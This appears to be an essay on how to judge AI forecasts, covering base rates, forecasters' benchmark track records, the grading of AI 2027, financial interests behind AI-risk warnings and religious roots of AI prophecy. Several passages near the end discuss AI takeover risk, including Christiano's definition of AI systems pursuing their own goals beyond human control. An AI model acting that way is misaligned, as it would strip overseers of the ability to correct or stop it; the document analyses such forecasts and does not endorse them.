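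Memory distorts both lists in similar ways. We remember a failed forecast if it was confident, gave a date and came from somebody famous, but we forget the engineer who expected a product in 2005 and got it in 2007. When a forecast comes true, the result soon seems so obvious that few people remember anyone doubting it, and when a denial comes true, nothing happens to remind us of it. So we can learn very little from a list of twenty failures about how often forecasts fail. Among thousands of forecasts, a determined critic could find twenty failures whether the failure rate was 20 per cent or 99 per cent. To estimate the rate, he would have to choose his sample before he knew how the forecasts had turned out.

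### One chance in twenty-two

Suppose he does this properly. He picks twenty prophecies of technological revolution without knowing their results, and finds that all twenty failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect next if the cases are alike and we began with no idea of the success rate, so that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

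(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If none of twenty prophecies came true, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will at 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. The estimate is above zero because twenty failures in a row would not be surprising even if one prophecy in fifty came true.

The listener should start from the probability of 1 in 22, or odds of 1 to 21, and then look at the evidence for this particular forecast. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 10 to 21, a probability of 10/31, or 32 per cent. The forecast is still more likely to be false than true, but a listener who dismissed it would be ignoring a nearly one in three chance that it is true.

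The critic can fairly ask where the ratio of 10 came from, since the failed prophets were impressed by their evidence too. He could check how many of them had evidence as good as the executive's. If five of the twenty did, false prophecies come with such evidence about a quarter of the time. Even if true prophecies always come with it, the likelihood ratio is at most 4, and the forecast's probability is at most 16 per cent. If none of the twenty had anything comparable, the ratio could be well above 10. Some early AI researchers relied on the belief that mastering chess would mean mastering the essence of human thought. A listener may reasonably think measured progress on a wide range of tasks is better evidence.

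A harder problem is that every forecast belongs to many reference classes, the sets of past cases whose success rates we use to judge a new one. The executive's forecast is a prophecy of revolution, a prediction about computing, and a three-year extension of a measured trend. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, has graded 69 of them, made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. If we count only full hits, Laplace's rule gives the next prediction a 34/71, or 48 per cent, chance of success. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise this to 90 per cent.

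So the choice of class alone could move the listener from 32 to 90 per cent. The State of AI predictions are a poor match for the executive's, because they look only one year ahead and mostly concern smaller events. Prophecies about colonies on Mars are a poor match too. Narrowing the class until it fits perfectly doesn't solve the problem, because it soon contains no past cases. Narrowing can also lead the listener to count evidence twice. If the class is "forecasts that extend a steep measured trend", its success rate already reflects how well steep trends predict, so the steepness of the executive's trend is no reason to multiply the odds again.

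The twenty failures may not be independent either. If they came from three circles of friends, and the members of each circle relied on the same mistaken assumption, they are more like three failures than twenty. Laplace's rule then gives the next prophecy a 1 in 5 chance of coming true, and the same evidence raises that to 71 per cent.

A revolution that happens only once will usually follow a long series of failed predictions. If AI transforms the economy in 2030, and somebody has announced every year since 1960 that it would do so within ten years, then the first sixty announcements were wrong and the sixty-first, made in 2020, was right. People who dismissed the 1975 announcement would have been justified, because such revolutions are rare and nothing special had happened. To know whether to dismiss the 2020 one, they would have needed to look at what computers could do by then.

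### Were past theories false too?

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about theories. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists have since rejected, including the theory that heat is a fluid. The *pessimistic induction* is the inference from such cases that today's successful theories are probably false too.

Peter Lewis replied in *Why the Pessimistic Induction Is a Fallacy* (2001) that this argument neglects base rates, meaning how common true theories were to begin with. Suppose scientists in 1800 considered 1,000 theories, of which 10 were true. All the true theories succeed in experiments, and so do 5 per cent of the false ones. About 60 theories succeed, and 50 of them are false. Success is still strong evidence, because it raises a theory's chance of being true from 1 to 17 per cent. If half of the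 theories scientists consider today are true, the same test picks out 500 true theories for every 25 false ones, so a successful theory is 95 per cent likely to be true. We therefore can't tell from the long list of past failures alone whether most successful theories today are true or false.

In the same way, many prophets with impressive evidence may have been wrong because revolutions were so unlikely in their day, not because the evidence was worthless. But the executive can't simply assume that his own day is different. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender pointed out in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004) that neither side in the dispute about science knows the base rates, and they recommended arguing about particular theories instead of all theories at once. For AI forecasts, this means asking what has changed since 1970 that bears on the particular forecast, such as what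 machines can now do.

### Correcting a forecast

Forecasts that have been wrong in a consistent way are still useful, because we can correct for the error. If AI milestones had on average taken 50% longer than forecasters predicted, we should read the executive's three years as four and a half. If some milestones had arrived on time and others had taken four times as long as predicted, we should allow for anything from three years to twelve. We should ignore his date completely only if past dates had no connection with what happened. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI dates deserve far more uncertainty, which makes very early arrivals more plausible as well as very late ones.

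To correct a forecast, we need to know whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress, and this can change. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress. Over the next two years, they underestimated it.

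### What AI can do

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on two tests as of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7 per cent, and the best system scored 50.3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent, and the best system scored 67.5. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence.

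The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the question to a more carefully chosen group. Between June and October 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and some of them *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. By 2025 there were answers to 38 of its 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

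| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the people with the best general forecasting records underestimated it more. The four errors are not fully independent, because better language models raise all of these scores together. The same people overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and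 superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favored the formula because they concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

Surveys of AI researchers show a more mixed pattern. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts from a 2016 survey with what happened. Researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still could not when the essay appeared. In a 2022 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, as Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 13-year revision shows that researchers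 thought they had been too cautious, though it is too early to check either forecast.

By the start of 2025, forecasters had become much more accurate about tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, most of whom had heard of it through an AI newsletter or social media. Half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so these are the sort of forecasters whom critics accuse of hype. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

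| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
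| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(A range in the second column means that OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher, while people were answering.) On the five tests of ability, the forecasters were nearly exact twice, too low twice and too high once. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Accuracy in forecasting test scores therefore doesn't show whose date for transformative AI is right. Someone can expect every score to rise quickly and still think the tests leave out most of what a job requires.

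More recent forecasts have also erred in both directions. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher recalls expecting AI to handle software tasks about 4 times as long as those it can handle in METR's test suite, if the results were cheap and easy to check. The actual figure seems to be around 20 times. But when tasks are picked at random from the work of AI companies, AI can handle only those a half or a third as long as in the suite.

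### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. It also predicted that OpenAI would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, which happened in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

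*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, had put reality only about a month behind the scenario. Such figures depend heavily on which predictions the grader includes and how he combines them, so any single figure should be treated with caution, especially when forecasters grade their own work. The scenario was also faster than some of its writers expected. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, so the 65 per cent figure measures the scenario's error rather than his own.

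The writers then corrected their forecast instead of discarding it. At 65 per cent of the original speed, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August 2026 they put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Part of the rise may come from dropping some older predictions from the count, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. That resembles the analyst who switches to a different curve when one goes flat, but the forecasters disclosed the change and made it because those predictions had come due. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also reports clear misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by the middle of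 2026, which had not happened, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted.

In November, Lifland and colleagues found that they had been too cautious about how much AI would speed up progress, which is central to the *AI 2027* scenario. They inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is five months ahead of the scenario, and even the most aggressive of their August models had given it less than a 4 per cent chance. Outsiders can check the 1.7 figure less easily than a SWE-bench score, because it rests on METR's estimate.

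These forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, mainly because AI was completing longer coding tasks than he had expected. By August, his median was November 2027. These revisions suggest that the forecasters are responding to evidence rather than making the same forecast regardless of it.

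*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its eight main predictions on track, two open and two too early to grade. The one clear error was the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind.

### Economic effects

Revenue was the biggest surprise in Epoch AI's survey. The forecasters expected three leading companies to have a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was nearly twice that. Some of the gap came from an outdated starting figure. Even from the correct one, tripling revenue in a year, at the high end of what many respondents expected, would have given only about $19 billion. The forecasters underestimated revenue, which is the opposite of the error we would expect if they were spreading hype.

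But revenue shows what customers will pay, not how much the economy has changed. The evidence on productivity has been less favourable to the forecasters. METR's randomised trial in early 2025 found that experienced software developers took longer when they could use AI. The *AI 2027* team later concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario was published. AI also received less public attention than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's respondents predicted three times the actual share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem. Public attention was also the largest error in the August grading of *AI 2027*, although the team suspects that it chose a poor measure.

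None of these forecasts concerns a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The 2022 tournament included questions about software's share of American output and about how many people in rich countries work or look for work, but they resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to survey a panel of experts about AI repeatedly, which should make it easier to see how their errors change. Until those results are in, people who say that forecasts of economic transformation always fail are generalizing from other technologies, and the case that such forecasts have been right relies on test scores and company revenue.

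### Catastrophe

Some scored forecasts are related to catastrophe. Epoch AI's respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They gave a 60 per cent chance of a rise for cyberattacks, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and only 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Forecasters had doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training. The ratings describe what a model could help people do, not harm that anyone has done with it.

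There is no comparable record of forecasts about human extinction or a takeover by AI, and there can't be a balanced one, since nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction. Nor can we judge these forecasts by the forecasters' accuracy on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had practically no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. The experts' better forecasts about mathematics tests therefore don't show that they are right about extinction or that the superforecasters are wrong.

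Some forecasts of catastrophe now have short deadlines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that AI systems could potentially take over within six to twelve months. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2027, many people will add this to the list of failed prophecies. How much that should count against the forecaster depends on the probability they gave. Suppose one person puts the chance of a takeover within a year at 20 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and a listener finds them equally credible. After a year without a takeover, she should have 45 per cent credence in the first person's view and 55 per cent in the second's. If both repeat their forecasts every year and ten years pass without a takeover, her credence in the first person's view should fall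 to about 11 per cent.

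## Do money and career interests explain AI forecasts?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against a track record, so critics who distrust such forecasts often ask who gains from them. The companies that warn about AI also sell it, and many people who study its dangers are paid to do so. Researchers have measured how much similar interests bias judgement in medicine and finance, which gives some idea of what to expect in AI.

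### Drug trials and share tips

Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on drugs and medical devices in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017). Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other trials found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would. Sponsorship is therefore a reason to give a favourable result less weight, but not to ignore it.

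The bias can be much larger when a company tests its own drug against a rival's. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Stephan Heres and colleagues examined company-sponsored comparisons of antipsychotic drugs and found that 90 per cent favoured the sponsor's drug.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials did about as well as others on the standard checks of quality. But a company can also test its drug against a weak dose of a rival, or choose which results to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) traced 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator, which judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per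 cent of the trials had succeeded, when the regulator's figure was 51 per cent. The executive who picks the steepest chart is also selecting favourable results, on a smaller scale.

Stock analysts at investment banks have a similar conflict of interest, because their banks want business from the companies they assess. Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman (2007) found that independent firms' buy recommendations outperformed investment banks' by almost 8 percentage points a year. But the banks' hold and sell recommendations outperformed the independent firms' by about 4.5 points. The banks' advice was more useful when it went against their interest, as with the executive's denial.

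Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) found that analysts whose banks had handled a company's share sale gave higher forecasts of its long-term growth than other analysts did, but their forecasts of its earnings were generally no higher. One explanation is that everyone soon finds out what a company earned, while few people check a five-year growth forecast. If AI companies behave the same way, their interests should distort their forecasts of next quarter's test scores much less than their forecasts for the next decade.

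### Who goes into the field?

Researchers who work on general AI tend to expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, as AI Impacts' figures showed. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found the same in a 2012–2013 survey, which asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2040 among 72 people who had attended conferences on general AI, and 2050 among 29 of the most-cited AI researchers.

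Self-selection explains that ten-year gap better than money does. Hardly anyone was getting rich from general AI in 2012, but people who thought human-level AI was a century away had less reason to attend a conference about it. Many who would have disagreed with the attendees had gone to work on something else, so the attendees' agreement with one another is weak evidence, though this doesn't show that they were wrong.

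Other influences on forecasts can be much larger. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74 years. The wording of the question mattered even more. Researchers asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a median of 45 years, while those asked when every occupation would be automated gave 122 years. A bias of a few years due to money would be hard to detect among differences of this size.

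Nobody seems to have measured how people's forecasts change when they acquire shares in an AI company, but there are individual cases, such as Shane Legg's. In 2009 he estimated that human-level AI would arrive in about 2028, and the next year he helped found the AI company DeepMind. In 2023, long after Google had bought DeepMind, he still gave an even chance by 2028. His stake in DeepMind can't have caused his 2009 forecast. But he could have kept the same date for fourteen years out of foresight or stubbornness, and to tell which, we would need to know how he responded to the evidence in between.

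### From advertising to extinction

The idea that a warning can serve as an advertisement predates the current dispute. According to Jacobin, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were academics and journalists. He argued that they repeated companies' claims about their own power but changed the tone from excited to alarmed. For example, social media companies told advertisers that they could steer people's behaviour, and critics repeated this as a threat to free will, although the evidence that the advertisements worked was weak.

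In September 2026 critics applied the idea to the companies' own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies him as Anthropic's alignment science lead. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

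Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed.

Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin appeared four days later. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, by the technology critic Paris Marx, came out the same day and argued that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors (Marx, 2026). The news outlet Zeteo published Marx's essay paired with one by Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is real. In October Serazio pointed out that Musk and others had issued much the same warning in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.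 He argued that companies that want to be the most valuable in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation.

The charge that money explains AI forecasts is hardest to answer when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate of $17 billion. Spending on this scale makes sense only if AI becomes enormously valuable, so the company needs investors to expect that. Warning about its future products implies that they will be powerful, just as boasting would, but it arouses less suspicion of exaggeration and makes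 the company appear to have a conscience. Nobody can show that the warning was wrong before investors buy the shares.

No one has to plan this, either. If investors prefer founders who think AI will change everything, those founders will get the money, hire people who agree with them, and become the people the public hears from. The forecast would then be common in AI companies whether or not it was true. Seymour also explains that people who believe the forecast keep building AI because they fear that careless people will build it if careful people like themselves stop.

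### What would each explanation predict?

People who warn about transformative AI may be making a sales pitch, may sincerely believe the warnings because believing them benefits them, or may sincerely believe them for other reasons. Critics and defenders both tend to ask only whether the warnings are a sales pitch or sincere, which treats the last two explanations as one.

| | The speaker is selling | Interest has shaped a sincere belief | Evidence has shaped a sincere belief |
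|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings come mostly before companies raise money | Belief becomes stronger as the stake grows | Warnings follow new results |
| Private talk | Calmer than in public | As worried as in public | As worried as in public |
| Costly acts | Hardly any | Some | Some |
| People with no stake | Mostly disagree | Mostly disagree | Many who know the evidence agree |

What a speaker says in private and what he gives up to act on his forecast can show that he believes it, but they can't show whether self-interest or evidence led him to believe it. When he formed the view and what people with no stake think are more useful for judging that.

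The timing of Anthropic's September warnings looks suspicious at first. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* complains that the company raised money, filed to go public, and then warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to build, "in that order". Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026) and sold its shares in November for a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The warnings therefore came after one round of fundraising and two months before a much larger one.

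AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come close to a fundraising round. If a company raises money every six months, and a critic is suspicious of every warning within three months of a round, then every warning is suspicious. A fair test would compare how often the company issues warnings when it is raising money and when it isn't. Anthropic also did not choose the date of Coxon's resignation, which set off the September statements. And Seymour himself notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, before there was a product to sell, although the money made since then may have made that fear more persistent.

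Private remarks can reveal that a public claim is a sales pitch. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, called a company "a piece of junk" while his firm was recommending its shares. Coxon describes the opposite pattern in AI, in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. He is only one witness, and nobody has published emails from the people he describes. But his account fits METR's finding that Anthropic's public estimate of its acceleration was lower than its private one.

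### What Anthropic told investors

If warnings of extinction are meant to attract investors, Anthropic should have emphasized them in its S-1, the document a company must publish for investors before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it several times in November.

Anthropic's S-1 contains many warnings, including one that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

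But the section's length is a poor measure of how much Anthropic stressed extinction, because it also covers regulation, the loss of key staff and a dispute with the Pentagon. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't expected to cause human extinction. Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the company had mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. In a video for investors, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles", though he also said that the company had to manage the risks carefully.

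The law complicates both readings. Companies have to disclose risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves out a serious one, but listing too many carries little legal risk. A warning in this section may therefore reflect only legal caution. Anthropic ran a greater legal risk with its claims about how well it was doing. Its statement that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress is both a warning and a claim of this kind. Anthropic lists it as a risk, and a cautious investor could see it as a danger, but an eager one could see it as the best news in the document.

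The filing counts against the simple version of the charge, because Anthropic seems to have thought that investors would rather hear about miracles than extinction. It also counts a little against the view that the company is equally candid with everyone. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but a reader of Mowshowitz's summary would not guess it. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar found a similar pattern among stock analysts in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014). Some analysts with a conflict of interest made glowing recommendations, which small investors follow, but gave less optimistic earnings forecasts. Comparing what a company tells different audiences is a better test than counting its warnings. A critic has to decide beforehand which pattern would count against the charge, because otherwise they could read both loud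 warnings to the public and quiet ones to investors as salesmanship.

### Who gave something up?

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in it would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, as Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026). This is strong evidence that he was not trying to promote Anthropic's shares. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, which might also gain value if his warning convinced investors that AI was about to become enormously powerful. He also became famous, with more than 115 million views of his post. A man after money seems unlikely to have given up the Anthropic shares, but we can't tell from his resignation whether three years among worried colleagues had distorted his judgement.

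Anthropic's own conduct is more mixed. It refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using them. In its filing, Anthropic warns that the dispute could drive away customers. So the company will accept losses for some of its principles, but the principle in this dispute has little to do with whether AI will escape human control. Anthropic has sacrificed less over that risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released one. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

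Critics can fairly ask why a company that fears extinction keeps developing AI at full speed. One answer is that it cares more about winning than it admits. Another is that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on, and a company that sincerely fears extinction might well believe this. The second answer is also very convenient for the company, in Worsnip's sense, which is a good reason to want to hear the argument from someone who doesn't work there.

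### People with less to gain

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction did not seem unreasonable, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Throughout his career, he and his colleagues had assumed that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His warnings don't obviously flatter him, since they involve admitting that his life's work may have been dangerous.

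Paul Christiano, who gave the main lectures, defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as they could. A few days later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

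Christiano is less of an outsider than Hinton. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, although Field describes him as "formerly of OpenAI". He said he was speaking as a private citizen. He also heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under control, and such organisations raise money more easily when people take the danger seriously. A listener should allow for that career interest just as she would for the executive's need for investors.

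His advice is hard to explain as salesmanship, though. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months. Christiano's proposal would let other companies catch up with the leaders, whereas critics sometimes suspect that established companies call for a slowdown to preserve their lead. He said he changed his mind because of METR's assessment of Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Someone who thinks he is biased can check whether this evidence supports a figure like 10 per cent.

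Neither man's opinion is independent of the other's, or of the companies', since they have all read one another for years. A survey can reach people less close to the companies. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Very few of them can have been motivated by Anthropic's share price. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no obvious stake either, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the experts. People without an obvious financial stake therefore disagree, which is evidence against both the claim that only people selling AI believe in the danger and the claim that every disinterested person who looks at the evidence becomes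 alarmed.

### Useful, caused or unsupported?

People who call AI forecasts a sales pitch often switch between three claims: that the forecasts benefit AI companies, that the companies make them for that reason, and that the forecasts lack good support. A vaccine manufacturer gains from forecasts of a bad flu season, but epidemiologists would make those forecasts anyway. Even if the manufacturer's own scientists were too quick to predict a bad season, hospital data might still support their prediction.

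Serazio and Marx make a plausible case that the warnings are useful, but how useful they are is less clear. Anthropic's filing lists regulation and reputational damage as risks, and talk of extinction makes both more likely. Investors paid more than the company had planned to ask, but its quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, which is enough to explain their enthusiasm without any contribution from Coxon.

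To show that people gave these warnings because they were useful, we would need evidence that they would have said something else if the warnings hadn't benefited them. The evidence on timing, private conversations and personal sacrifices gives little support to the idea that the staff are lying, and Seymour doesn't think they are. But money could still determine which sincere people become prominent. If it does, the number of AI executives who believe the warnings is weak evidence that the warnings are right, but this is no objection to the reasons any one of them gives. Samrat X and Sharma similarly suggest that the bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may also kill us.

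Whether people sincerely believe a forecast is a separate question from whether it has good support, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, mostly keeps the two apart. He thinks that AI will not kill everyone by 2030 and that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful. Yet he defended Coxon against people who had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, or dismissed him as a junior employee. Marcus thinks that Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, is a good witness to what people there believe, and that they probably do believe the forecast. But he doesn't think building AI makes someone an expert on how the rest of the world works.

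He rejects the forecast because of what he believes about AI and the world. He doesn't think that machines are trying to take over, or that they are superintelligent yet. Even if they were superintelligent and trying to take over, he says, nobody has explained convincingly how they would kill every human. The last objection is stronger against Hubinger, who spoke of killing all humans, than against Christiano. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he considers the loss of control a disaster even if they don't.

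Marcus argues from what AI can do, so events can prove him wrong. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he published a list of failings he had drawn up in the summer of 2025, when he wrote that he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists at anything except menial work. The mathematical results that alarmed Christiano have since made that claim out of date, but they don't show how everyone would die, which Marcus also asked.

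## Does descent from religion or science fiction discredit a forecast?

Serazio and Marx explain AI forecasts by what the companies want now. Other critics look further back, to religion and science fiction.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books about robotics and AI. These books present the body's limits as a source of frustration and describe a hoped-for virtual world shared with intelligent machines. They predict that people will enter it by copying their minds into computers, and will become immortal because a copy can be copied again.

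In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the forecast of transformative AI back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, declared that a technological *singularity*, a point at which progress becomes almost infinitely fast, was inevitable. Ray Kurzweil then treated the growth of computing power as one instance of a law that had held since the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini find the same confidence in exponential growth in recent writing by Sam Altman and by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. They say that discrediting the forecast is not their main aim, but they conclude that the arguments for it owe more to faith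 in technology than to science.

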